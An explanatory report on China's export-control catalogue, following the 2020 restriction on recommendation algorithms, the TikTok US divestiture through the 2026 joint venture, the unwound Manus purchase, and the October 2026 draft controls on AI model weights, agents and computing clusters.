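# China's 2020 export control on recommendation algorithms, the TikTok sale, and the control of AI models

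## What did China restrict in August 2020, and how did that affect a sale of TikTok?

TikTok is a short-video app that belongs to ByteDance, a Chinese technology company. Its recommendation algorithm, which ByteDance trains on users' behaviour, chooses the videos each person sees. In the summer of 2020, the United States was citing national security to press ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and China changed its export rules so that ByteDance would need a government licence to export the algorithm. The dispute between the two governments lasted until January 2026, when a joint venture took over parts of the American business. In October 2026 China proposed adding the weights of large AI models to the same export list.

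On 6 August 2020, President Donald Trump signed an order barring people and companies under US jurisdiction from dealing with ByteDance from mid-September. A second order, on 14 August, gave ByteDance 90 days, until 12 November, to sell or spin off TikTok's American business. The administration argued that Beijing could force the company to hand over data on American users, though *Sinotech* (Altieri and Della Rocca, 2020) noted that some observers thought the data had little security value. TikTok sued, and meanwhile Oracle, a software company, and Microsoft, bidding with the retailer Walmart, were negotiating to buy the business. *Bytedance to obey China tech export rule as Tiktok sale nears* (TechNode, 2020) cites a CNBC figure of $20 billion to $30 billion for the price.

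On Friday 28 August, with the talks apparently close to a result, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its Ministry of Science and Technology revised the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export for the first time since 2008. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The law firm Steptoe counted 150 categories in the old Catalogue, 33 prohibited and 117 restricted. Many had little to do with computing, such as methods of making certain teas or rearing pandas. The ministries added 23 categories to the restricted list, altered 21 existing ones and deleted nine. These 53 changes took effect the same day.

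### The entries tied to TikTok

The revision names no company. The items that mattered to ByteDance are in clause 45 of the ministries' official annex, *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》调整内容* (2020), which adds five items to an existing restricted category, "information processing technology". Item 21 reads, in full, "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis". "Push" here means choosing content and sending it to the user, and translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translate the phrase as personalised recommendation technology. Item 18 is "artificial intelligence interactive interface technology", such as speech recognition, microphone arrays, voice wake-up and "interactive understanding". The other three items cover speech synthesis, the scoring of spoken language and the automatic marking of exams.

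Item 21 fits TikTok closely, while item 18 is a looser fit because its examples describe a voice assistant better than a video feed. Neither item has a threshold, although in the same annex the ministries restrict imaging spectrometers only above 500 channels. Item 21 has no minimum number of users, performance measure or exception for ordinary commercial software, so as written it covers the recommendation system of any Chinese shop or news app.

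The ministries put the recommendation item in an existing category, as the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out, so it belongs among the 21 alterations. Press reports, including Caixin's *Who Will Be Affected by China's New Tech Export Restrictions?* (2020), mistakenly counted it among the 23 additions. The difference doesn't affect the licence requirement, but it matters to the argument about motive below.

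### What a buyer would need

A contract to sell "the algorithm" could cover several separate things: the design, the source code that implements it, the parameters the software has learned, the data on users' behaviour, and the know-how of the engineers who keep it running. ByteDance later showed how separable these are by publishing the design of one of its recommendation systems in *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022).

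Monolith stores an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, for each user and each item that appears often enough to justify the memory it uses. A model uses these numbers to predict how a given user will respond to a given item. When someone clicks on or likes an item, the system logs the action and combines it with the features recorded for that request to make a new training example. Training servers adjust the numbers, and about once a minute the system copies the changed ones to the servers that handle user requests. The updates are this frequent because a person can lose interest in a subject within minutes, whereas language and images change slowly.

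Anyone can read the paper by Liu and colleagues, but nobody could run TikTok from it. Outsiders can repeat the test of its embedding tables on MovieLens, a public set of 25 million film ratings, but not the test on a live ByteDance model with around 1,000 such tables. ByteDance's production models usually take up several terabytes. The paper also doesn't describe TikTok specifically. The product it names is BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance offers to other businesses.

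A buyer of TikTok's American business would have acquired its users and the new data they continually generated. With the source code, it could have trained new parameters on that data. A copy of ByteDance's existing parameters would have saved time at the start, but without further training it would have become outdated as new videos and users arrived. The code and the engineers' know-how were therefore the hardest parts to replace. China Briefing's *Why is China Introducing New Export Controls?* (2020) warned foreign buyers generally that technology from China can be almost useless without the related know-how, patent rights or technical services.

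### How the licence works

The Catalogue is based on China's Foreign Trade Law and on the Regulations on Technology Import and Export, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in December 2001. The Regulations' English text, available from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes a two-round procedure, with the negotiation between the rounds.

As the exporter, ByteDance applies, not the American buyer. The Regulations name the national trade ministry, MOFCOM, as the authority, but it has delegated applications to provincial commerce departments, which have 30 working days to decide. They review the trade and technical aspects of the proposal, including whether it conforms with China's policies on foreign trade, industrial exports and technological development. These tests are broad, so an official who wanted to refuse could easily find a reason.

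If the authorities approve, they issue a letter of intent. The exporter may begin "substantive negotiation" with the foreign party and sign a contract only after receiving this letter. The exporter then submits the letter, a copy of the contract, a list of the technical material it will hand over, and proof of both parties' legal status. The authorities have another 15 working days to check that the contract is authentic and to grant or refuse the export licence. The contract takes effect on the day they issue the licence, so the buyer has no enforceable right to the technology until then.

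ByteDance had done this in the wrong order through no fault of its own, because it was already deep in negotiations when the technology became restricted overnight. On the Monday after the revision, about ten and a half weeks remained before Trump's deadline of 12 November. If officials used all the time allowed for the two reviews, these would take nine weeks, leaving ByteDance about a week and a half to agree terms with a buyer.

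Under the 2001 text, a company that exports without a licence can face charges of smuggling, illegal business operation or divulging state secrets. In lesser cases the trade ministry can confiscate the illegal income, fine the company one to five times that amount and revoke its licence to trade abroad. A company that exceeds the terms of its export licence faces a fine of one to three times the illegal income.

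### A veto over technology

Bloomberg's *Beijing confirms it has the right to make or break TikTok* (2020) described the change as effectively giving Beijing the right to block a deal, which is true of a deal that included the algorithm. The Regulations define technology export as moving technology from inside China to outside it "by way of trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation". They cover patent licences, trade secrets and technical services as well as sales, so ByteDance could not avoid the rule by licensing the algorithm instead of selling it. The State Council's revised text of November 2020, *Administrative Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Technology Import* (2020), keeps the same definition.

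Shares in an American company, a brand name and a user base are not technologies on the Catalogue, so ByteDance could have sold them without a technology export licence, provided the sale did not include the code or technical support. A trade lawyer who spoke to Caixin made a similar distinction, saying that the list covers the licensing and transfer of intellectual property but not ordinary sales of technology products. The distinction is less clear when a company's assets include listed technology, because selling the company also transfers the technology. The same lawyer thought that foreign investment in Chinese technology firms might also fall under the restrictions.

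The restriction may not have covered a sale of TikTok, because the app already ran abroad. ByteDance had argued that TikTok was based offshore and outside Chinese law, according to Caixin's *China Fights Back With Potential Spoiler for U.S. TikTok Takeover* (2020). If a full copy of the code was already on American servers, transferring it to a new American owner would arguably move nothing out of China. This argument works only if the business could run on that copy without updates or engineers from China.

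MOFCOM could block the transfer of the algorithm to a buyer, but it could not keep TikTok open in the United States. Bloomberg judged that a delay in Beijing made an American ban before the November election more likely. If MOFCOM had refused the transfer, it would have protected the technology, but ByteDance might have lost its American market.

### Cui Fan's advice and ByteDance's reply

Cui Fan, a trade professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, was the first to publicly interpret the new rule as applying to TikTok. In an interview published by the state news agency Xinhua on 29 August, the day after the revision, he said items 18 and 21 might cover ByteDance's technology. He said the company's foreign businesses had grown on technical support from China, and that supplying core algorithm services to overseas branches was already a typical export of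 technical services. CGTN's *Planned TikTok deal entails China's approval under revised catalogue* (2020) reports in English his central point that the business would very probably need software code, or the right to use it, transferred out of China, whoever the new owner was. This also answered the offshore argument, because the export he described was the continuing supply of technology, not the change of owner.

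Cui advised ByteDance to study the revised Catalogue and to consider seriously whether it had to suspend substantive negotiations. This was close to a plain statement of the law, given the order of steps in the Regulations. But the translator's notes to CSET's *Revisions to the Content of the Catalog of Prohibited or Restricted Technology* interpret the interview as a sign that the leadership was moving towards blocking the sale, and the choice of an academic rather than an official as a way to keep open the option of approving it. That is a plausible reading of how Xinhua works, but it is an inference.

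ByteDance said on Sunday 30 August that it would "strictly comply with" the revised rules. Its general counsel, Erich Andersen, said the next day that it would follow the laws of both countries. The Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had slowed over the weekend, and by mid-September the Washington Post had reported that ByteDance had told Microsoft the algorithm was not for sale. It is hard to say how much the export rule contributed to either development. ByteDance's other apps, including Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, also depend on recommendation technology, and the company had commercial reasons not to hand it to a rival.

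### Routine update or response to Washington?

MOFCOM's spokesman, Gao Feng, called the revision a routine adjustment that targeted no company and had nothing to do with TikTok (Zhong, 2020, *'No bias in tech export curbs'*). The ministry had published draft revisions in July 2018, two years before Trump's orders. China's technology exports had also grown from $20 billion in 2013 to $32.1 billion in 2019, and the 2008 list was out of date. In *调整限制出口技术目录,势在必行*, the commentator Song added that in 2018 the United States had marked 14 classes of emerging technology, including AI, for export control.

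The annex supports part of this account. Most of the changes have nothing to do with TikTok. For example, two of the new entries concern cashmere goats. All 23 new categories have numbers beginning with 18, and the first two digits of a Catalogue number stand for the year of publication. This suggests that officials drafted these categories in 2018 and expected to publish them that year.

But the recommendation item is not one of the 23. It is listed under an older category and number, so its position doesn't show whether officials had it in the draft from the start or added it in August 2020. After two years of preparation, the ministries published the revision two weeks after the order to sell, with immediate effect, which suggests a connection to China's dispute with the United States. An intellectual-property lawyer told Caixin that the timing was clearly a response to TikTok, and a law-firm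 commentary on JD Supra described the rule as apparently "aimed squarely" at the sale. Even *Experts* (He, 2020), a collection of supportive opinions in the state-owned China Daily, presented the revision as "a precise lever" over technology deals that harmed Chinese companies abroad.

The two accounts are compatible. Most likely, the ministries already had a long-delayed revision at hand, and the TikTok orders determined when they published it. Whether the orders also led them to add item 21 depends on the wording of the 2018 draft, which Gao's remarks don't make clear.

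### The entry since 2020

The restriction remained in place after the TikTok negotiations that made it famous. In December 2022 MOFCOM proposed a shorter Catalogue in *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022). A year later it published the final version, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), and repealed the 2020 announcement. The number of categories fell from 164 to 134, but the recommendation item stayed and was expanded with a list of components: learning users' preferences, sensing them in real time, modelling the features of content, matching content to preferences, and the large-scale distributed computing that supports all this. The list ends with "and so on", so it is not exhaustive.

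By contrast, the ministries narrowed the other entry relevant to TikTok, on AI interactive interfaces, to technology specifically for Chinese and for China's minority languages, so it no longer covers most of an English-language app. From then on, the case for requiring a licence for TikTok's algorithm depended almost entirely on the recommendation entry.

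## What happened to the algorithm when TikTok's US business was sold?

ByteDance appears to have kept the algorithm. Since 22 January 2026, a joint venture with mostly American owners has been responsible for TikTok's US recommendation algorithm, which runs in Oracle's cloud. ByteDance reportedly still owns the technology and charges the venture for a licence. A September 2020 plan, made weeks after China revised the Catalogue, divided the work in a similar way.

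### The plans of 2020 to 2023

That month ByteDance turned down Microsoft and chose Oracle and Walmart, which were to hold 12.5% and 7.5% of a new company, TikTok Global. Oracle would have stored American users' data and inspected the source code. ByteDance said the plan involved no transfer of algorithms, but on 24 September it announced that it had applied to Beijing's commerce bureau for a technology export licence. The plan could need a licence even without a transfer of algorithms, because the Chinese rules also cover technical services, which TikTok Global would have depended on ByteDance to provide.

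American pressure then eased. Two courts blocked Trump's ban on dealings with ByteDance, and President Joe Biden withdrew it in 2021 (D.C. Circuit, 2024). The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended a separate case over Trump's order to sell while ByteDance and the Biden administration looked for an alternative to a sale.

ByteDance made its last proposal in August 2022. Under this plan, a separate American subsidiary would run TikTok in the United States, and the US government would have to approve its senior managers. Oracle would inspect the source code, including the recommendation engine, and the government could order a shutdown in some circumstances. TikTok carried out parts of the plan voluntarily, under the name Project Texas, and moved the American version of the recommendation engine into Oracle's cloud. But ByteDance's employees, some of them in China,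 would still have written the code. The administration rejected the plan because it doubted it could monitor compliance and did not trust ByteDance to comply in good faith.

In March 2023, with Washington again demanding a sale, MOFCOM said that selling TikTok would involve exporting technology and so require a licence under Chinese law. Cui Fan had offered the same interpretation as an academic in 2020.

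### The 2024 law and the courts

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance completed a "qualified divestiture". A deal qualifies only if the president determines that it meets two conditions. First, it must end a foreign adversary's control of the app, which rules out a Chinese stake of 20% or more. Second, it must prevent "any operational relationship" between the American business and its former affiliates under Chinese control, including "any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm".

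The condition on cooperation conflicted with the Catalogue. A buyer could meet the condition by taking over the algorithm completely, which required ByteDance to get a Chinese licence, or by building a replacement. It would have suited Beijing better for ByteDance to keep the algorithm and support it from China, but Congress seemed to have ruled that out.

In its petition against the Act, TikTok (2024) argued that it had no real choice between divestiture and closure. China's export rules were one of the main obstacles to a sale, and the D.C. Circuit considered them in December 2024 when it ruled on TikTok's claim that the Act took its property without compensation. The judges accepted that the rules might make a forced sale "more difficult if not impossible", but held that China, not the Act, caused this difficulty. Otherwise, they reasoned, a foreign adversary could use its own laws to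 make an American law unconstitutional. They also said TikTok could sell assets without the recommendation engine, including its users, brand and codebase. The judges did not have to decide whether China would refuse a licence, since TikTok would have lost on this point either way.

TikTok also objected to the government's description of the engine as "based in China", because the engine now ran in Oracle's cloud. The court thought this made little difference as long as ByteDance's engineers, including those in China, continued to develop the source code. Cui had used similar reasoning to argue that the Chinese rules applied to TikTok.

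The Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland, Attorney General* (2025) upheld the Act unanimously, two days before the ban took effect, without discussing China's export rules. The justices noted that the government did not dispute TikTok's claim that a sale within the Act's 270 days was commercially infeasible. They upheld the Act because of the data TikTok collects, and they applied the same reasoning to the clause on algorithms. According to the government, ByteDance used data on American users to train the algorithm in China and would not agree to stop.

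### From the ban to a settlement

TikTok went offline for several hours when the deadline passed. On 20 January 2025 Trump, newly back in office, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the Act until April, and renewed the order in April, June and September. According to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*, the Act allowed only one 90-day extension, and only with evidence of significant progress towards a compliant deal.

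In April, White House officials believed they were close to a deal to move TikTok into a new American-owned company. The deal fell apart when China backed out after Trump announced new tariffs, according to *TikTok agrees U.S. joint venture deal with Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX* (Ortutay, 2025).

The two governments agreed on a framework in mid-September, at trade talks in Madrid. Wang Jingtao, deputy head of China's internet regulator, said they had reached a basic consensus on several points, including the licensing of the algorithm's intellectual property. He added that China would review the technology exports involved. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, concluded that the two governments' statements were compatible only if China authorised ByteDance to export the algorithm's intellectual property to the venture, and the venture then controlled how the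 algorithm ran.

On 22 September, a White House official also expected that a Chinese agency would need to issue an export licence for the algorithm, according to Export Compliance Daily's *TikTok Will Be Majority Owned, Controlled by US Investors, White House Says*. Three days later, Trump determined in *Executive Order 14352* (2025) that the planned deal would be a qualified divestiture, and he suspended enforcement for another 120 days. The law firm Thompson Hine noted that the framework agreement was not public. ByteDance and the investors had signed binding agreements by 18 December, and the deal closed on 22 January 2026, a day before the 120 days ran out.

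### What the venture announced

Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* gives the public terms. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each hold 15%. ByteDance holds 19.9%, just under the Act's limit, and eight other investors share the remaining 35.1%. Ortutay reported that TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told staff in a December memo that affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold 30.1% of the venture. Chew sits on its seven-member board, which has an American majority.

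The venture will "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US user data and keep it in Oracle's cloud. Oracle will help review the source code, and the venture will decide what content to remove. Retraining changes only the learned parameters, so the design and source code will stay as ByteDance wrote them unless the venture's engineers rewrite them.

TikTok's global organisation keeps e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States, and "global product interoperability", which lets American users and creators remain part of the worldwide service. These businesses are valuable. *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) cites an estimate that TikTok's shop accounts for almost a fifth of American sales through social media. Gordon suggests that the venture's limited role may explain its low valuation of about $14 billion. That figure came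 from Vice President JD Vance and is well below the price CNBC reported in 2020.

On the venture's first weekend, during protests in Minnesota against the immigration agency ICE, users accused it of suppressing posts critical of Trump. The venture blamed a power outage at a data centre. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his office had confirmed cases of suppression and ordered the state's justice department to investigate. Neither account shows that anyone had changed the algorithm.

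### Who owns the algorithm, and did China license it?

The venture's announcement doesn't identify the algorithm's owner. The claim that ByteDance kept the intellectual property and licenses it for a fee comes from Chew's December memo and later reporting that repeated it, according to Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026). Gordon also cites a Bloomberg report that the fee could reach half of the venture's US profits. Chew's claim is probably true, because he was in a position to know and Wang had described the same kind of arrangement in September. But without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether the licence covers future versions of the code, whether it ever expires, or what happens if ByteDance or Beijing wants to end it.

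The consultancy Trivium China argues that, if the reports are right, ByteDance gave up little beyond majority control of the company that oversees data security. It compares this with Apple's position in China, where a local government owns the data centre operation that holds Chinese users' data. Caixin's *With U.S. Deal Done, TikTok Merchants and ByteDance Face New Challenges* (2025) describes the deal less favourably to ByteDance, as forcing the company to "cede control over data and algorithms". Both descriptions can be right, because an owner can license software and still lose control over how the licensee runs it.

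There is less evidence about whether China granted an export licence. The venture did not mention one when the deal closed, and neither did the state-owned China Daily. Li (2026), in *TikTok inks joint venture deal for US operations*, says only that in late December MOFCOM called for a solution that complied with Chinese law and balanced the parties' interests. MOFCOM may have granted a licence without announcing it, so the public statements about the closing don't show whether it did.

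The Internet Governance Project asked in 2025 whether any such licence would cover maintenance by ByteDance's engineers in China. If it did, the venture would have a better product but would find it harder to show that it had stopped cooperating with ByteDance. Otherwise, the venture would have to maintain a very large system that other people built.

### The dispute over the 2024 law

The White House's defence of the deal depends on who operates the algorithm. In the order, the Trump administration found that the deal puts "the operation of the algorithms and code" under the venture's control, which would make ByteDance a supplier and minority shareholder. The order also requires "trusted security partners" to retrain and monitor every recommendation model that uses American data. This partly answers the concern the Supreme Court relied on, that ByteDance was training the algorithm in China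 on that data. The administration also has a procedural advantage. Under the Act, the president determines whether a divestiture qualifies, so a challenger has to persuade judges to overrule him on a question of national security.

Critics doubt that a licensed algorithm can meet the Act's terms. In *Newly Signed Deal Offers Pathway for Chinese Company ByteDance* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues that the deal probably breaks the law because ByteDance keeps control of the source code and might use it to manipulate content. The institute urges Congress to demand details of the licence. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, raised a similar concern about the algorithm before the deal was final.

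The critics have the better reading of the text. Congress barred "any operational relationship" and gave cooperation on the algorithm as one example. Companies in TikTok's global organisation handle advertising and e-commerce for the American app and connect it to the worldwide service. That is hard to reconcile with the ban, even if ByteDance's engineers never work on the American algorithm again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in a separate opinion in the Supreme Court case, also read the Act as barring collaboration on the algorithm even after a qualified divestiture.

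A court may decide the question. On 5 March 2026 the Public Integrity Project, a legal group, petitioned the D.C. Circuit on behalf of two software engineers in California. The engineers own shares in Alphabet and Meta, which compete with TikTok, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. They argue that the deal "facially violated" the Act, and Reuters' *Trump, Bondi face lawsuit over approval of ByteDance TikTok US asset sale* (2026) reports that they want to force a renegotiation. They also object to the five postponements, which they say total more than 450 days, according to Net Influencer. The last two postponements overlapped, so the delay was about a year, roughly four times what the Act allowed.

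The petitioners may struggle to show that the deal injured them, which they must do before a federal court will consider whether it was lawful. The administration also maintains that only the attorney general may enforce the Act. The case was still open in June 2026.

In July the Justice Department interpreted a different law, which bans TikTok from government devices. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes the opinion, in which the department reads "own" to mean holding a controlling stake and concludes that the ban does not cover the venture's app. Techdirt objects that Congress named TikTok in the ban and that ByteDance still holds 19.9%. The opinion supports the administration's position on ownership, but a company can cooperate in running an algorithm without owning the business that uses it.

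### Did the export control cause this outcome?

The control probably helped ByteDance keep the algorithm, but it does not explain why TikTok survived in the United States. Both governments negotiated on the assumption that China had to approve any transfer, and the reported result matches what Chinese officials described in Madrid. The Internet Governance Project cites an Asian investor who told the Financial Times that a licensing deal was Beijing's bottom line.

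Under the Catalogue, licensing and selling both need MOFCOM's approval, so the preference for a licence must have come from the officials who applied the rule or from ByteDance.

ByteDance had its own commercial reasons to keep control of the algorithm, and its proposals of 2020 and 2022 both left it in charge of development. It would probably have resisted selling the algorithm even without an export rule. Still, a company about to lose a market of 170 million users might sell something it would rather keep. The clearest effect of the export control was that, after August 2020, ByteDance could no longer sell the algorithm without the Chinese government's approval.

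The change between 2022 and 2025 came mostly from the US government. The Biden administration rejected Oracle's supervision as inadequate as long as ByteDance wrote the code, but Trump accepted it together with a new ownership structure. Gordon sees ownership as the main difference between the joint venture and Project Texas. China's restriction on recommendation technology was in force throughout, so it cannot explain the change. If Trump had enforced the Act in January 2025, ByteDance would have kept its algorithm and lost its American users.

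China stopped the April deal over tariffs, which shows that it could block an agreement, but it may not have needed the Catalogue to do so. The US government told the D.C. Circuit that the Communist Party committee inside ByteDance had at least 138 members at its Beijing office in 2022, including senior managers. With that much access, the Chinese government could probably have blocked a sale informally. The export rule gave it a public and lawful reason to block one, and the Internet Governance Project thinks that displaying this power was part of the deal's value to Beijing.

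A buyer could also have avoided the Catalogue by buying the users and the brand and building a new recommendation algorithm. The D.C. Circuit's list of saleable assets points to this option, which fits the American law better than a licence does. But TikTok had told the court that its app was "highly integrated" with ByteDance's systems, so replacing the algorithm would have been slow, and users might have left if the new feed was worse. Once Washington would accept the existing algorithm under new management, the investors had little reason to take that risk.

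## How has China extended the same control to AI models?

In December 2025, the same month ByteDance signed its TikTok agreements, Meta bought Manus, a company that had developed its product in China and then moved to Singapore. The Chinese government used its power over foreign investment to order the parties to undo the purchase. In October 2026, it proposed adding the most advanced AI models, and agents like those Manus makes, to the Catalogue.

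### The Manus acquisition

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The agent became widely known in the spring of 2025, and the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, according to the journalist Rong (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. Meta paid about $2 billion for the company and planned to build the agent into its products, such as the Meta AI assistant.

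Chinese officials began investigating within two weeks of the announcement, and in January 2026 MOFCOM said it was reviewing the deal under the export-control rules. But the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, ended the deal on 27 April through foreign-investment security review, a separate power to prohibit foreign purchases on national-security grounds. Its review office issued a one-line notice that prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw. The office gave no detailed grounds, so the notice doesn't show whether officials objected mainly to losing the technology, the engineers or the company.

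The Catalogue would have been hard to apply to this case. It had no entry for AI agents, and the ministries had narrowed the closest entry, on AI interactive interfaces, in 2023. The last revision before the Manus order, which CSET translated, dates from July 2025 and added methods of making lithium-ion batteries. MOFCOM would also have had to identify which technology had left China and when. Investment review doesn't depend on a list, which may be why the government preferred it. However, the NDRC never explained why buying a Singapore-based company counted as investing in China.

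In August Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was operating independently again. The parties could return shares and software, but Meta's engineers would keep whatever they had learned about the product.

A research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai criticised the company's route as "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning it had washed off its Chinese origins before the sale. Rong calls the Singapore company a shell, which is harsh given that the business had moved its core staff there, but argues convincingly that the case pushed the government towards a general rule. New State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. Rong says these rules govern where Chinese AI companies go and who owns them, while the Catalogue identifies the technologies the state wants to keep.

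### From the July talks to the October draft

TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a July Financial Times report that MOFCOM was discussing such a rule with AI and semiconductor companies. These included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and the talks covered limits on sending important training data abroad, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Two people involved said the aim was to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and top start-ups, which closely fits the Manus case.

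Chinese officials had not yet settled on a policy. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The newsletter advised businesses that relied on Chinese open-weight models to have a backup supplier. Anyone may download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers it learned in training, and run it with enough computing power.

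On 16 October, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft revision of the Catalogue in Announcement No. 48 (2026). The draft would add 40 technologies: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26.

MOFCOM's spokesperson called the revision routine and denied that it targeted any country or company, much as Gao Feng had in 2020. The spokesperson also said, in written answers to journalists, that other major economies already control such technologies and that China wanted to prevent their misuse. Some entries support this explanation. The ministries would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and would restrict exports of technology for using AI to find software vulnerabilities. The concern about takeovers is easier to see in the conditions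 for registration, described below.

The ministries gave companies more warning than in 2020, consulting leading companies first and taking public comments until 15 November. They also attached numerical limits to most of the new entries, which they had not done for recommendation technology.

### Which models the draft restricts

For large models, the restriction applies to the core technology, which includes the weights, the source code and checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. By Rong's summary of the annex, a model's technology becomes restricted if it meets any one of three tests:

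- its developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for the learned numbers;
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The first two tests can give very different results for the same model. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, the word or piece of a word they are processing. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token: two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. For a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

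6 × 40 billion × 20 trillion = 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is about a twentieth of the compute threshold, and its 1.5 trillion parameters are three-quarters of the parameter threshold. Because it falls below both, its weights are restricted only if it ranks in the global top ten. If it used all its parameters for every token, the same training run would take about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model would be restricted whatever its rank. With 40 billion active parameters, its developer would have to train it on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the compute threshold.

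The ranking test therefore matters a great deal for efficient models, and it is the hardest of the three to apply. A developer can estimate compute and parameters before training starts, but a model's rank depends on what competitors release and on who does the ranking. A model might be eighth on a list that emphasises programming and fifteenth on one that emphasises general conversation. Its rank will also fall as better models appear, so a restricted model could become unrestricted within months. The fixed thresholds, by contrast, will cover more models as developers train larger ones. MOFCOM says it will adjust the Catalogue and remove technologies that are no longer advanced, but to do so officials will have to keep up with the field.

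Rong applies the tests to several current models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, below the limit, but Rong places it in the global top ten, so it resembles the worked example. Even so, the restriction would have little effect on DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open versions of Kimi and Qwen, because the ministries exclude technology that is already public. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so the exclusion does not cover it.

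The draft would also restrict exports of models based on their training data. China's data-security law distinguishes "core" data, which bears directly on national security or the basic functioning of the economy, from a broader class of "important" data. Companies could not export models that they train on core data and use to provide services, and they would need a licence to export models trained on important data. A small specialised model could therefore be restricted even if a much larger general one was not.

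### Agents, chips and computing clusters

The draft also covers the software that turns a model into an agent. Rong lists three capabilities, any one of which would make an agent's technology restricted. The first is breaking a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on the subtasks. The second is coordinating at least 60 agents working at once, with limits on how long they take and how often they disagree. The third is choosing correctly among at least 200 outside tools 90% of the time and combining three or more of them at the same success rate.

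These percentages mean little without an agreed set of tasks, because an agent that completes 95% of simple subtasks may complete far fewer difficult ones. Rong expects the thresholds to affect workplace agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu if the companies transfer the technology or install it abroad. Manus's agent is broadly similar, but whether it would meet the thresholds depends on how officials measure it.

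A second rule covers agents that make fast decisions in changing conditions. It applies only to agents that meet all its conditions, which include responding within 200 milliseconds, controlling at least ten units and beating 90% of humans on standard games. Rong links this rule to military technology but notes that it could also cover the systems Chinese companies have built to play StarCraft II and similar games. The companies could still sell the games abroad, but they might need a licence to export the decision-making software behind them. Exports of high-performance agents designed mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work would be prohibited, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also reports.

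The remaining AI entries include chip design and computing clusters. The chip limits can apply to designs for manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below, a threshold several generations behind the most advanced processes, but a company may still sell the finished chips. For clusters, the main threshold is 10,000 accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. A Chinese company would need a licence to supply a complete data centre of that size to a customer in the Middle East, or to sell the source code of its management system.

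### Exporting a model and offering a service

Whether a company needs a licence depends on both what the model can do and how the company supplies it. MOFCOM's spokesperson said the central question is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A customer abroad who uses an API sends requests over the internet and receives answers, but the weights stay on the provider's machines. Installing the model on machines abroad moves the weights out of China, so it counts as an export.

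| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers it abroad through an API, website, app or online software service | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a light version on users' own devices | Not an export of the model |
| Runs it in the company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Export, with an automatic licence |
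| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| Supplies weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

An ordinary licence involves the two rounds of review that ByteDance faced in 2020. MOFCOM promises that companies using automatic licences can in effect export as soon as they file. It offers the same treatment to Chinese companies that build and run their own data centres abroad, have chips made there, or take part in joint research using foreign resources. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes, would get further help with exports for training and shared technology.

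The exemption for devices doesn't follow from the spokesperson's own test, because a model that runs on a phone in Jakarta has left China. Officials probably regard such models as low-risk because the models have to be small enough for the device. The first and third rows also overlap somewhat. If a company serves API customers from a data centre in Singapore, the service is not an export, but placing the weights there is.

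This line is more favourable to companies than Cui Fan's reading of the rules in 2020, which counted ByteDance's continuing services to its overseas branches as exports. An API customer also receives a continuing service from China, but MOFCOM does not treat this as exporting the model. The two views are compatible if Cui meant only the code and engineering support that let an overseas branch run the software itself.

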